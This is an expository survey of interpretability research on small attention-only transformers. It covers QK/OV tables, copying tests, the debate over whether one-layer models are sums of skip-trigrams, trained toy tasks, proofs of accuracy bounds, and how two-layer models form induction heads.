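Each positive eigenvalue belongs to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. The combination might be narrow, such as different capitalizations of one word, or broad, such as all plural nouns. Its weights usually have both signs, so it's often better to think of it as two opposed groups. If singular nouns have positive weights and plural nouns negative ones, attending to a singular noun raises the logits of singular nouns and lowers those of plural nouns, and attending to a plural noun does the reverse.

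In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common and many eigenvalues are complex. The models' OV tables looked like this before training. After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. Dividing the sum of a head's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values can summarize them in a single score, which is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and near 0 for a random matrix. By the eigenvalue test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the tables by hand.

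They also point out that the test can go wrong, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even though some tokens lower their own logits. A table for two tokens is enough to show this:

| Output ↓ / source → | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|
| cat | −1 | −2 |
| dog | 3 | 4 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect copying score even though it doesn't copy. Attending to "cat" lowers the logit of "cat" by 1 and raises the logit of "dog" by 3.

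The eigenvectors explain how this happens. They are (1, −1) with eigenvalue 1 and (2, −3) with eigenvalue 2, and they point in almost the same direction, only about 11 degrees apart. To express "cat" on its own, we have to subtract one from a multiple of the other:

(1, 0) = 3 × (1, −1) − (2, −3)

The table leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the second, which gives (3, −3) − (4, −6) = (−1, 3). Both eigenvectors "copy" themselves, but the doubled one outweighs the other, so the result for "cat" changes sign. This could not happen if the eigenvectors were at right angles.

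Elhage and colleagues describe positive eigenvalues as evidence of copying "on average". The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, which are each token's effect on its own logit. In the example that sum is 3, so tokens raise their own logits on average, even though "cat" does not.

An alternative is to count how many tokens raise their own logits, using the entries on the diagonal. Only one of the two tokens does so in the two-token table, so this test detects the problem. In the trained models, the diagonal entries were mostly positive, as the eigenvalues had suggested. A stricter version counts how often a token raises its own logit more than it raises any other token's. But this version can reject heads that copy in a broader sense. For example, a head might respond to any of "he", "his" and "him" by adding 1 to the logits of all three. The eigenvalues of this small table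 are 3, 0 and 0, so the head passes the eigenvalue test. It fails the stricter diagonal test because no token raises its own logit more than it raises the other two.

This case is plausible, since in slightly larger models Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with choosing pronouns and conjugating verbs. A looser test would be whether a token is among the few whose logits it raises most. This test also allows for variants of a word that differ in capitalization or a leading space, but someone has to decide how many tokens count as "few". The researchers thought none of the tests defined copying fully reliably, and kept the eigenvalues as a working summary.

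One can apply the same kind of diagonal test to a QK table, where a large diagonal means that tokens attend to copies of themselves. *Copy Suppression* (2023) applied it to a head in the language model GPT-2 that attends to an earlier token the model is about to predict again, and lowers that token's logit. The researchers used unembedding vectors for the destinations and the output of the first MLP layer for the sources, because GPT-2 has MLP layers and they could not simply put embeddings on both sides of the QK matrix. In the resulting table, 95.72% of the diagonal entries were the largest in their row. The researchers add that this idealised setup does not completely match how the head functions, so even this clear result needs checking against the running model.

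### In what sense the model is understood

The full tables of a one-layer model with 12 heads have more than 60 billion entries, while the model has only about 80 million weights. Every entry is meaningful, but there are roughly 800 times as many entries as weights. Elhage and colleagues compare the model to a compressed Chinese room, after the thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without knowing the language. Decompressing it leaves the reader with "a giant pile of cards". They hoped to find a decomposition that would summarize the tables better than a list of the largest entries, but they had not settled on one.

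Another weakness of the list is that sorting a source token's column in the QK table compares scores from different rows, while the softmax compares scores only within a row. Suppose a ten-token text includes "keep", and "in" gives every token a score of 5, while "at" gives "keep" a score of 3 and the others 0. The column for "keep" ranks "in" above "at". But "in" spreads its attention evenly and gives "keep" a weight of 0.1, whereas "at" gives it about 0.69. Subtracting each row's average would fix this example, but in general the right baseline depends on which other tokens are in the text, and Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly correct way to normalize the rows.

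Small entries can also mislead, because they don't show that the model has failed to learn a connection. A head may have a weight of zero for a pair of tokens only because another head already makes that prediction. Correlated tokens cause a similar problem, as they do in linear regression. If two tokens nearly always occur together, the model can attach a prediction to either one or divide it between them, and its outputs will be almost the same.

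Later work suggests that sharing between heads is common in larger models too. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. Each replacement consisted of 100,000 features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that ideally stand for something a person can name. Each feature could move information using its own weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that the natural units of attention don't correspond to individual heads. The evidence comes from running a model that has MLP layers, so it doesn't establish how much sharing there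 is in a one-layer attention-only model, but it does make a head-by-head reading of the tables look less reliable.

Elhage and colleagues ask whether one-layer models are now "fully understood". They think so in one sense, the way we understand a giant linear regression from its coefficients or a large database from knowing what a query does. Anyone can look up an entry in the tables and know which tokens it relates, and no unknown algorithm remains. But the tables contain far too much for a person to hold in their head. Since an ordinary one-layer neural network is a generalized linear model, the researchers did not find it very surprising that a single attention layer is "mostly" one as well. The exception is the softmax, which makes tokens compete for a head's attention. Critics have argued that this competition lets a one-layer model do things that no set of skip-trigrams can.

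## Whether a one-layer model is a set of skip-trigrams

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the description of a one-layer model as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams to be a mathematical claim, and argued that it is false. The attention weights at a position sum to one, so a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others. A source token's contribution therefore depends partly on tokens outside the skip-trigram. For example, in the four-token model above, replacing "saw" with "dog" cut the weight on "cat" from 0.71 to 0.44.

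That example only shows that the size of an effect can vary. Shlegeris also found a task that a one-layer model can solve but no sum of skip-trigrams can.

### The counterexample

Suppose the only texts are the four strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the fourth letter from the first three. If the first letter is A, then C in second place means the fourth letter is T, and D means it is F. If the first letter is B, the reverse is true. The fourth letter is T if the first letter is A or the second is D, but not both, which is the exclusive-or function.

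No single earlier letter helps, because T follows half of the strings containing A, and the same is true of B, C and D. Adding up their effects doesn't help either. Let s(A) be the amount that A contributes to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and define s(B), s(C) and s(D) in the same way. The current token is always Q, so everything else adds up to a constant *k*. To get all four strings right, the model needs

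s(A) + s(C) + k > 0

s(B) + s(D) + k > 0

s(A) + s(D) + k < 0

s(B) + s(C) + k < 0

Adding the first two lines shows that s(A) + s(B) + s(C) + s(D) + 2k is positive, but adding the last two shows that it is negative. Letting the contributions depend on position would not remove the contradiction, because each letter occurs in only one position.

Two attention heads can solve the task. Shlegeris gave them scores of 100,000 and −100,000, but 10 and −10 are enough. The table below shows the scores from Q to each source letter, after the usual scaling, and what each head adds to the logits if all its attention is on that letter.

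| Source | Head 1: score | Head 1: adds | Head 2: score | Head 2: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | 10 to T | 0 | 10 to F |
| D | 0 | 10 to F | 0 | 10 to T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

Take the text ACQ. In head 1 the scores are −10, 0 and −10, and raising *e* to these powers gives 0.000045, 1 and 0.000045. C gets a weight of 0.9999. In head 2 the scores are 10, 0 and −10, which give 22,026, 1 and 0.000045, so A takes nearly all the attention and C gets only 0.00005. The other texts work the same way:

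| Text | Weight on second letter, head 1 | Weight on second letter, head 2 | Added to T | Added to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 9.999 | 0.0005 |
| ADQ | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 9.999 |
| BCQ | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 9.999 |
| BDQ | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | 9.999 | 0.0005 |

The model predicts the right answer for each text, at odds of about 22,000 to 1 over the wrong one. Even with scores of 3, 0 and −3, the two weights would be about 0.91 and 0.05, and the correct letter would still be much more likely than the wrong one.

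In head 1, B turns the head off by attracting the attention and contributing nothing to the output. A search for skip-trigrams by large entries would miss this, because the columns for A and B are zero in both OV tables. The search would find "C ... Q T" and "D ... Q F" in head 1, and "C ... Q F" and "D ... Q T" in head 2. Adding these up would wrongly suggest that the model can't predict whether T or F follows Q. The two-head solution for the "keep" phrases in the previous section uses the same method.

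Longer patterns would fix this case, since a table with entries for "A ... C ... Q T" could store all four strings. But Shlegeris points out that the softmax makes all the scores in a text interact, so for patterns of any fixed length, there are tasks that a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can solve and the patterns can't. One head is enough to do something such patterns can't, though exclusive-or is a clearer example.

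Shlegeris also gave a hypothetical example from ordinary text, in which a head attends to nouns in news articles and raises the probability of related nouns. Its skip-trigrams would be unhelpful in a Python program, so the head might attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing when it attends to one. If a noun scores 5 and the other 19 tokens in a text score 0, the noun gets a weight of 0.89. Adding one keyword with a score of 10 cuts this to 0.007. Shlegeris didn't claim that language models do this, only that nobody should rule it out without evidence.

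### The reply

Chris Olah, who co-wrote "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", welcomed the example but drew a different conclusion. He regards a skip-trigram as just a pair of table entries, in which the QK entry gives how strongly the head tends to apply it. When a text contains several skip-trigrams with different QK values, they compete for the head's attention, and this competition solves the exclusive-or task.

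Olah compared this to protein binding. A protein has an affinity for each possible partner, and a high-affinity partner can block a lower-affinity one. A biologist has to account for blocking to predict what happens in a cell, but the affinities are still correct and still the right thing to put in a table.

Olah conceded that the example was new. The group knew that skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realised that this could produce such behaviour, and Olah planned to link to the example in a list of corrections to the paper. Olah also thought that the paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" might have misled readers. "Independent" was meant to describe the heads, each of which adds its own output, and not the skip-trigrams within a head.

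Shlegeris agreed that the bigram table can be read from the embedding and unembedding, and allowed that skip-trigrams might still be a fairly good approximation for models trained on real text. Participants in a research programme had looked into this, and Shlegeris's rough summary of their results, which included no figures, was that such a model is "somewhat but not excellently" described by bigrams and skip-trigrams. Shlegeris had seen no persuasive evidence either way on whether the approximation is useful in practice.

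The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as understanding a weight. Shlegeris wants to be able to say what role a parameter plays without looking at the other parameters or the training data (whether interpretation can ever do without the data is a wider dispute). The score of 10 for B fails this test because its purpose is clear only next to the zeros for C and D. On its own, it shows only that the head attends to a letter from which it copies nothing. Elhage and colleagues ask only that every entry relate known tokens and that no unknown algorithm be left.

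There seems to be no real conflict over the mathematics. The QK and OV tables, together with the position terms and the softmax, reproduce a one-layer model exactly, but a list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths does not. The original sentence can easily be read as saying that the model is such a list, and Shlegeris is right that this is false. The correction doesn't change the tables, but it does mean that each entry has to be read against the other scores in its row.

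### Other effects of sharing attention

Neel Nanda, another of the framework's authors, thought it was clear that one-layer models don't literally consist of skip-trigrams. He listed several other things they probably do, but the list was a quick brainstorm, not a set of measurements.

A head's attention can decay with distance. In "keep ... in mind" the two halves are usually close together, so a "keep" from three paragraphs earlier should count for little. A head can achieve this by lowering scores more at greater distances. Its attention must still go somewhere when no skip-trigram applies, and a marker at the start of the text can receive it if the marker's score is fairly high. The distance effect comes from the position terms, which the QK table leaves out.

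Another is what happens when the source token occurs more than once. Suppose a head attends only to the start marker and to copies of a token A. The weight on all the copies together then depends on how the two scores compare:

| Copies of A | Marker scores 0, A scores 10 | Marker scores 5, A scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.99998 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.999995 | 0.063 |

In the first case, a single copy of A saturates the head, and further copies have no effect. In the second, the effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, so the head counts them. The OV entry for A could be the same in both cases. Nanda guessed that trained models fall somewhere in between.

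A head could also detect the type of text. Words such as "return" and "yield" are far more common in Python code than in novels. If every destination token attends to them, the head can raise the logits of all tokens that are common in code. These patterns are in a sense ordinary skip-trigrams, but Nanda thought they deserved separate treatment because the natural way to build such a detector is to let the total attention to these words level off once the text contains enough of them.

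The list includes skip-trigrams that switch off other skip-trigrams, as in the Python example. It also includes heads that attend to the previous token almost regardless of the current one. A tokenizer may split "can't" and "don't" so that both end in the same token, and then only the previous token distinguishes the two words.

### A trained model that picks the right name

Training a small model on a task that seems to need such effects can provide evidence that training produces them. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari trained one-layer models on a simplified version of a known language puzzle. In "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to ...", the next word should be "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. Adhikari kept only the names, so each sequence has a start marker, two different names,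 a repeat of one of them, a second marker and then the answer. The answer is "John" for "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" for "John Mary John".

With six names there are 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The residual stream had 8 dimensions, and the models had no MLP layers or layer normalisation. A model with one head gave each of the two names in the text a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads, each half as wide, got every sequence right.

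Adhikari writes that skip-grams can't do this task and compares the result to Shlegeris's argument. This is true of skip-trigrams that ignore position. Suppose each occurrence of a name adds *a* to its own logit and *b* to the logit of every other name. After "John Mary Mary", the logits are

John: a + 2b

Mary: 2a + b

any absent name: 3b

John scores higher than Mary only if *b* is larger than *a*, and higher than the absent names only if *a* is larger than *b*, so John can't outscore both. Giving each name its own numbers wouldn't help, because the task treats all names alike. Averaging any working set of numbers over every relabelling of the names would give a working set with a single *a* and a single *b*.

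However, skip-trigrams that take position into account can solve this task by addition alone. They add 1 to the logits of the first and second names and subtract 1 from the logit of the third. The repeated name then has a logit of 0, like the absent names, and the correct name has a logit of 1. So this task, unlike the exclusive-or strings, does not require competition.

The trained model's solution resembles this sum. The first head attends about equally to the first two names and copies them. Its copying score on the previous section's eigenvalue test is 1, the maximum. The second head puts about half its attention on the repeated name, and its output points mostly along the correct name minus the incorrect one. When the model adds the two outputs, the incorrect name largely cancels. One head alone fails because attention weights are positive, so a head that copies names can't subtract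 the third one.

The attention maps need some care. They show the second head attending to the repeated name and to the correct answer, whether the answer came first or second. No head in a one-layer model can switch like this between two texts with the same first two names. The ratio of its weights on those names is

e^(score of first name − score of second name)

and the third name doesn't appear in it. But an average over many texts can still give that impression. Suppose a head gives "John" a score of 4 and "Mary" a score of 0 wherever they occur, and ignore the markers. For "John Mary Mary" the weights are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. For "Mary John John" they are 0.01, 0.50 and 0.50. On average, the first name, which is the correct answer in both texts, gets 0.49 and the other two positions get 0.26 each. The head looks as if it finds the answer, when in fact it always prefers "John", and "John"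 has to share the attention with its own copy when it occurs twice.

Adhikari also trained the two-head model without position information, which is a fairer test of what competition can add. The model reached about 70% accuracy. A fixed preference between the two names would give 50%, so competition may be helping, but the model falls well short of solving the task.

### From reading the tables to proving an accuracy

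Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) study a cleaner case in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer models, each from a different random start, to find the largest number in a list of four. The vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 63. Each model has one head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no biases or MLP layers. On average, the models get 99.92% of all lists right.

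The tables show that they do it in a simple way. In the QK table, the score hardly depends on the destination token and rises steadily with the source number, by about 1.24 for each step, so a number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number just below it. The table's largest singular value is around 620 times the next, so this preference for larger numbers accounts for nearly all of the table. In the OV table, the diagonal entries exceed the others by about 22 on average, so the head copies whatever it attends to. The smallest numbers are an exception, but this rarely matters because few lists contain only those numbers. The direct path and the position terms are small. When the position terms were deleted from the attention scores, the models' average accuracy stayed at 99.93%.

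Every number in the list would raise its own logit by a similar amount if the head attended to it fully, so the output depends on how the attention softmax divides the weight among them. The hardest lists for this mechanism repeat the runner-up, as in 35, 35, 35, 36. Here 36 gets 3.44 times the weight of each 35, which gives it 53% of the attention, still more than the three copies combined. If the attention score rose by less than 1.10 per step (the logarithm of 3), the copies would outweigh it. A sum of skip-trigrams could in principle solve the task another way, by having each number lower the logits of all smaller ones. The trained models instead copy the numbers they attend to and give larger numbers more attention.

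Gross and colleagues then used this reading to prove lower bounds on each model's accuracy from its weights. The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million lists, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations.

A shorter proof uses the separation into a direct path, a QK table and an OV table. Because the head's output is a weighted average, mixing different smaller numbers in a list can't do more harm than repeating the worst of them. The proof therefore only needs to check lists with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model gets all the simplified versions of a list right, it must also get the list itself right. The proof assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, so it needn't try every order. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% with about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than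 the exhaustive check.

Still shorter proofs avoid going through all the triples. They rely on more of the interpretation, for example that the attention score depends almost entirely on the source number, and assume the worst possible value for whatever it doesn't explain. The best of them guarantee 70.2% with about 2^21 operations. The guarantee drops for the same models because small unexplained parts, each assumed to be as harmful as possible, add up. Approximating the embedding, query and key matrices one at a time, before multiplying them, increased the worst-case errors so much that the guarantee became worthless.

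The method also works for longer lists. Checking every list of 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3. The proof based on triples took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

These guarantees cover every possible input, including lists that no test would sample, and they fully account for the competition between tokens. That supports Olah's view that the tables remain the right objects. But the setting is very favorable. The number of triples grows with the cube of the vocabulary, from about 260,000 for 64 tokens to 125 trillion for 50,000, and natural language has no single ordering that determines which token should win.

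### Rules for absence and counting

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked directly for competition in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with MLPs that was trained on real text. Their rules relate features, whereas the tables of Elhage and colleagues relate tokens. They used the query and key weights to compute an attention score for each pair of input features. They also computed a value score for each input feature, which measures how strongly it activates a given output feature of the head. The attention scores correspond to QK entries and the value scores to OV entries.

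They distinguish three kinds of rule. The familiar kind is the skip-gram rule. For example, one first-layer feature becomes active at "then" if the text contains an earlier "If". An absence rule adds an exception. Another first-layer feature becomes active at the "com" of a web address, because "com" attends to the earlier "://". In a Twitter address, however, the feature stays inactive, because "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" (an attention score of 0.097 against 0.079), and the value score of "twitter" is slightly below zero. Shlegeris had imagined this kind of off switch for Python keywords, and here it appears in a model that nobody had built to demonstrate it.

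Counting rules arise when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times, much like the unsaturated head in Nanda's example. The researchers isolated only a few counting rules.

Absence rules appear to be common. Friedman and colleagues took the strongest skip-gram rule for each output feature and checked whether some other input feature attracts more attention and has a negative value score. They report such a distractor for over a quarter of first-layer features in one part of the paper and over a third in another, and the share rises in later layers. A distractor matters only if it appears in the text, which happened in 5% to 25% of the examples that contained the skip-gram pattern. Those examples had lower activations on average. Inserting distractor words into other texts also lowered the activation,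 and inserting more copies lowered it further, which is better evidence that the distractor is the cause.

The researchers also tested how well skip-gram rules alone predict whether a feature is active in a given text, using a sample of 100 features per head. They plotted precision (the share of predicted activations that really occur) and recall (the share of real activations that the rules predict) against the number of rules, and found that around 100 rules describe a majority of the features well. Features in higher layers need more rules, and the predictions for them are still worse. The measured precision is probably too high, because the test compared each feature's most strongly activating texts with random texts in which it was inactive, and a random text seldom contains a near miss, such as a web address with "twitter" in it.

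This method uses data in several places. Both sets of features come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. The autoencoders for the heads' outputs were trained on 2 billion tokens of web text. Given the features, the researchers could rank the rules from the weights alone, by multiplying the attention score by the value score. They also ranked the rules by their measured influence on a small set of training texts. With few rules, this second ranking had higher recall but somewhat lower precision.

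In the first layer, the input features correspond closely to tokens, so an "If ... then" rule is easy to state. The output is harder to describe, because the learned feature that the rule activates has no formal description. The rule predicts when the feature becomes active, but not which next token will become more likely as a result.

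## How two layers make an induction head

If a story introduces a character named Mira Tolland and mentions "Mira" again a page later, a reader expects "Tolland" to come next. A head in a one-layer model attends from the second "Mira" to "Tolland" only if its QK table gives that pair a high score, and training can't provide a useful entry for every name someone might invent. The key at "Tolland" depends only on that token and its position, so it doesn't indicate that "Mira" came just before it.

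An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in the second layer of their two-layer models, after the first layer has added information to the residual stream.

### Three kinds of composition

Let *g* be a head in the first layer and *h* a head in the second. When *h* acts, the stream at each position contains the token's embedding plus the outputs of all first-layer heads. Head *h* takes its input from this sum through three matrices, so it can use the output of *g* in three ways.

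In Q-composition, the query matrix of *h* reads what *g* wrote at the destination position, so the query can depend on earlier tokens as well as the current one. In K-composition, the key matrix reads what *g* wrote at a source position, so *h* can attend to a source token because of the tokens before it. In V-composition, the value matrix reads what *g* wrote at a source position, so *h* passes on information that *g* had already moved there from elsewhere.

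Q- and K-composition therefore change where *h* attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. We can see this difference in the equations by expanding the logits and the attention scores separately.

### What the second layer adds to the logits

As before, x_j = W_E t_j is the embedding at position *j*, and we ignore layer normalisation. After the first layer, the stream at position *j* is

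x_j + Σ_g Σ_k A^g_jk W_OV^g x_k

Each second-layer head multiplies this by its own OV matrix and averages over positions with its own attention weights. Multiplying everything out gives the logits at position *i*:

W_U W_E t_i

\+ Σ_g Σ_k A^g_ik (W_U W_OV^g W_E) t_k

\+ Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

\+ Σ_h Σ_g Σ_k (A^h A^g)_ik (W_U W_OV^h W_OV^g W_E) t_k

The first three lines give a direct path and an OV table for each head, as in a one-layer model. The last line is new and comes from V-composition. With 12 heads per layer, it has 144 terms, and the whole sum has 169.

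Elhage and colleagues call each of these 144 terms a virtual attention head because it has an attention pattern and an OV matrix, like an ordinary head. The attention pattern is the product A^h A^g, whose rows still sum to one, and the OV matrix is W_OV^h W_OV^g. For example, if *g* and *h* both give 0.9 of their attention to the previous token and 0.1 to the current one, the virtual head gives 0.81 to the token two back, 0.18 to the previous token and 0.01 to the current token. The researchers often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already serve that purpose. A virtual head could also do something more abstract, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

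In the two-layer model that "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies most closely, the virtual heads contributed little. With only V-composition, a two-layer model would be much like a one-layer model with extra heads. The larger change from adding a second layer is in the attention patterns.

### What the first layer adds to the attention scores

For a second-layer head *h*, the score between destination *i* and source *j* multiplies two stream vectors, and both now include first-layer outputs. Write o^g_i for the output of *g* at position *i*. Leaving out the position vectors and the division by 8, the score is

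(x_i + Σ_g o^g_i)ᵀ W_QK^h (x_j + Σ_g o^g_j)

Elhage and colleagues expand this with six-dimensional tensors, but Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, show that ordinary matrices are enough. There are four groups of terms:

| Uses first-layer output in | Term |
|---|---|
| neither | x_iᵀ W_QK^h x_j |
| the query (Q-composition) | Σ_k A^g_ik x_kᵀ (W_OV^g)ᵀ W_QK^h x_j |
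| the key (K-composition) | Σ_k A^g_jk x_iᵀ W_QK^h W_OV^g x_k |
| both | Σ_k Σ_l A^g_ik A^g′_jl x_kᵀ (W_OV^g)ᵀ W_QK^h W_OV^g′ x_l |

With 12 first-layer heads, each second-layer head has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 terms, again 169. The term that uses no first-layer head is the familiar QK table.

Each K-composition term contains another table of tokens by tokens:

W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_OV^g W_E

Its rows are destination tokens, as before. Its columns are the tokens that *g* attended to from the source position, rather than the source tokens. If *g* always attends to the previous token, the entry in row "Mira" and column "Mira" is the score from the current token "Mira" to any position directly after a "Mira". The table comes from the weights alone, but using it requires knowing where *g* attends.

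These terms go through the softmax of *h*, which normalizes them together with the scores of all other positions. Unlike the virtual heads, they don't reduce to a single head that moves information between positions.

### The minimal induction head

An induction head needs a previous-token head in the first layer and K-composition. We can build one in a toy model with only three tokens, A, B and C. The model's residual stream has nine dimensions, divided into three blocks of three. The embedding writes the current token into the first block as a one-hot vector. The second block will hold the previous token, and the third will hold the prediction. The unembedding reads only the third block.

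The previous-token head *g* attends one position back, using the position terms described earlier for one-layer models. Its OV matrix copies the first block of the source into the second block of the destination. After the first layer, each position holds its own token and the token before it.

The second-layer head *h* compares the first block of the destination with the second block of each source. The score (after the usual scaling) is 5 if the two blocks hold the same token and 0 otherwise. The OV matrix of *h* takes the source's own token from the first block, multiplies it by 5 and puts it in the third block.

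Take the text A B C A. The last token is A, so the head gives a high score to any position whose record is A:

| Position | Token | Record of previous token | Score from the last A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

Raising *e* to the scores gives 1, 148.4, 1 and 1, so B gets 148.4/151.4 of the attention, or about 0.98. The head adds 4.90 to B's logit, 0.07 to A's and 0.03 to C's. The model therefore gives B a probability of about 98%.

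Multiplying the weights shows how the pieces fit together:

| Product | Value in the toy model |
|---|---|
| QK table of *h*: W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E | 0 everywhere |
| K-composition table: W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_OV^g W_E | 5 × identity |
| OV table of *h*: W_U W_OV^h W_E | 5 × identity |
| Virtual head: W_U W_OV^h W_OV^g W_E | 0 everywhere |

The K-composition table has large entries only where the row and the column are the same token. The OV table of *h* is a copying table. The ordinary QK table of *h* is all zeros, so a researcher who looked only at that table might conclude that the head attends evenly to everything. The entries for the virtual head are also zero, so *h* does not copy the previous-token record. If it did, it would raise the logit of A along with that of B.

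In a real model, the rank limit on a head's tables rules out exact matching and copying. Approximate versions are enough if matching tokens usually score higher than others and copied tokens usually get the largest logit increase.

### What the toy model leaves out

A head at the first position can attend only to itself, and its attention weights must sum to one, so it would record A as the predecessor of A. The table omits this record. If it were included, *h* would split its attention evenly between positions 1 and 2. A special marker at the start of the text prevents this, because the first A then records the marker as its predecessor. With this fifth position added, B still gets about 0.97 of the attention.

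If the current token hasn't occurred before, every score in the toy model is 0, so the head copies a little of every token. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, an induction head that finds no match attends to the start marker instead and does nothing.

A score of 5 also works only for short texts. Among 2,048 tokens with a single match, it gives the right token only 0.07 of the attention, and the score must rise to about 11.5 to bring that back to 0.98. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, gives a general bound. If the best score exceeds all others by γ in a text of *n* tokens, the attention weights differ from full attention on the best position by at most 2*n*e^(−γ) in total. The score therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

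If the current token has occurred several times, the minimal head averages over what followed. In the Cookbook's example string, ACABDACDCA, C has followed A twice and B has followed it once before the last A. With a match score of 5, C gets about 0.66 of the attention and B gets 0.33. To copy only the most recent successor, the head needs a small extra term that favours later positions.

Matching on more than one token resolves some of these ties. In the text A B C D B E A B, the minimal head attends equally to C and E because both come after a B, but only C comes after "A B". To favor C, the query must include the token before the current one, and the key must include the token two positions before the source. Comparing them adds a term to the attention score that uses first-layer output in both the query and the key. If a match on this term also adds 5, C scores 10 and E scores 5, and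 C gets 99% of the attention. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends further back, presumably for this purpose. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives explicit weights for the general case, with *k* first-layer heads that copy the last *k* tokens and one second-layer head that compares them.

The separate blocks are a convenience. Any rotation of the stream would hide them, and the record doesn't need its own dimensions. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes a construction in which the previous-token head multiplies the embedding by a random matrix before writing it. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular (in 768 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.04), so the record barely interferes with the token embeddings in the same stream. The second-layer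 head's weights then pair each token's embedding with the randomly transformed version of the same embedding. Multiplying the matrices through to tokens recovers the same-token table, as before.

Models can also learn this division of labour in training. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), models learned to find and copy matching vectors. As their error dropped, the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads at the same time.

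### Why one layer is not enough

The informal reason is that B and the second A "initially have no shared information", as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) puts it. The first layer has to bring the earlier A to B before a head can match B with the second A. This is not yet a proof, because competition for attention lets a one-layer model do some things that no sum of skip-trigrams can, and it might conceivably help here too.

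Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a small one-layer transformer cannot do this task on long texts. The task is to give, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a small one-layer transformer could do this, two people could use it to communicate more efficiently than is possible.

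Alice has a list of *k* bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and *k*. Without knowing Bob's number, Alice sends him one message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position in her list. The message must be at least *k* bits long, because with fewer bits, two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would give the same answer for both at a position where they differ.

Now suppose they share a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. They build a text in which Bob's tokens alternate with Alice's bits, ending in a question mark. Bob's tokens are all 0 except for a question mark just before the bit that Bob needs. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the text is

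0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?

The last token is a question mark, and 0 followed the earlier question mark. The correct output is therefore 0, Alice's second bit.

Neither Alice nor Bob knows the whole text. However, a head's output at the last position is a weighted average, and in a one-layer model each token's weight and value depend only on that token, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of the bits without knowing Bob's tokens. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of the bits' values and the logarithm of the bits' total weight. Bob combines these with the contributions of the other tokens and computes the model's answer.

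Suppose the model has *h* heads, width *m* and *p* bits of precision per number. Alice's message then takes *hmp* bits, up to a constant factor, and must contain at least *k* bits. Since the text has *n* = 2*k* + 1 tokens, *hmp* must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

For two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant width are enough, with precision proportional to log *n*. Going from a thousand tokens to a million doubles the two-layer requirement but multiplies the lower bound for one layer by a thousand. In this sense, one layer needs exponentially greater size.

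The proof allows any position encoding and any function for turning the final vector into an answer, so adding an MLP of any size after the attention layer would not help. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same argument for a related task, showing that a one-layer model needs size proportional to the number of edges in a graph to find where a given point's only outgoing edge leads.

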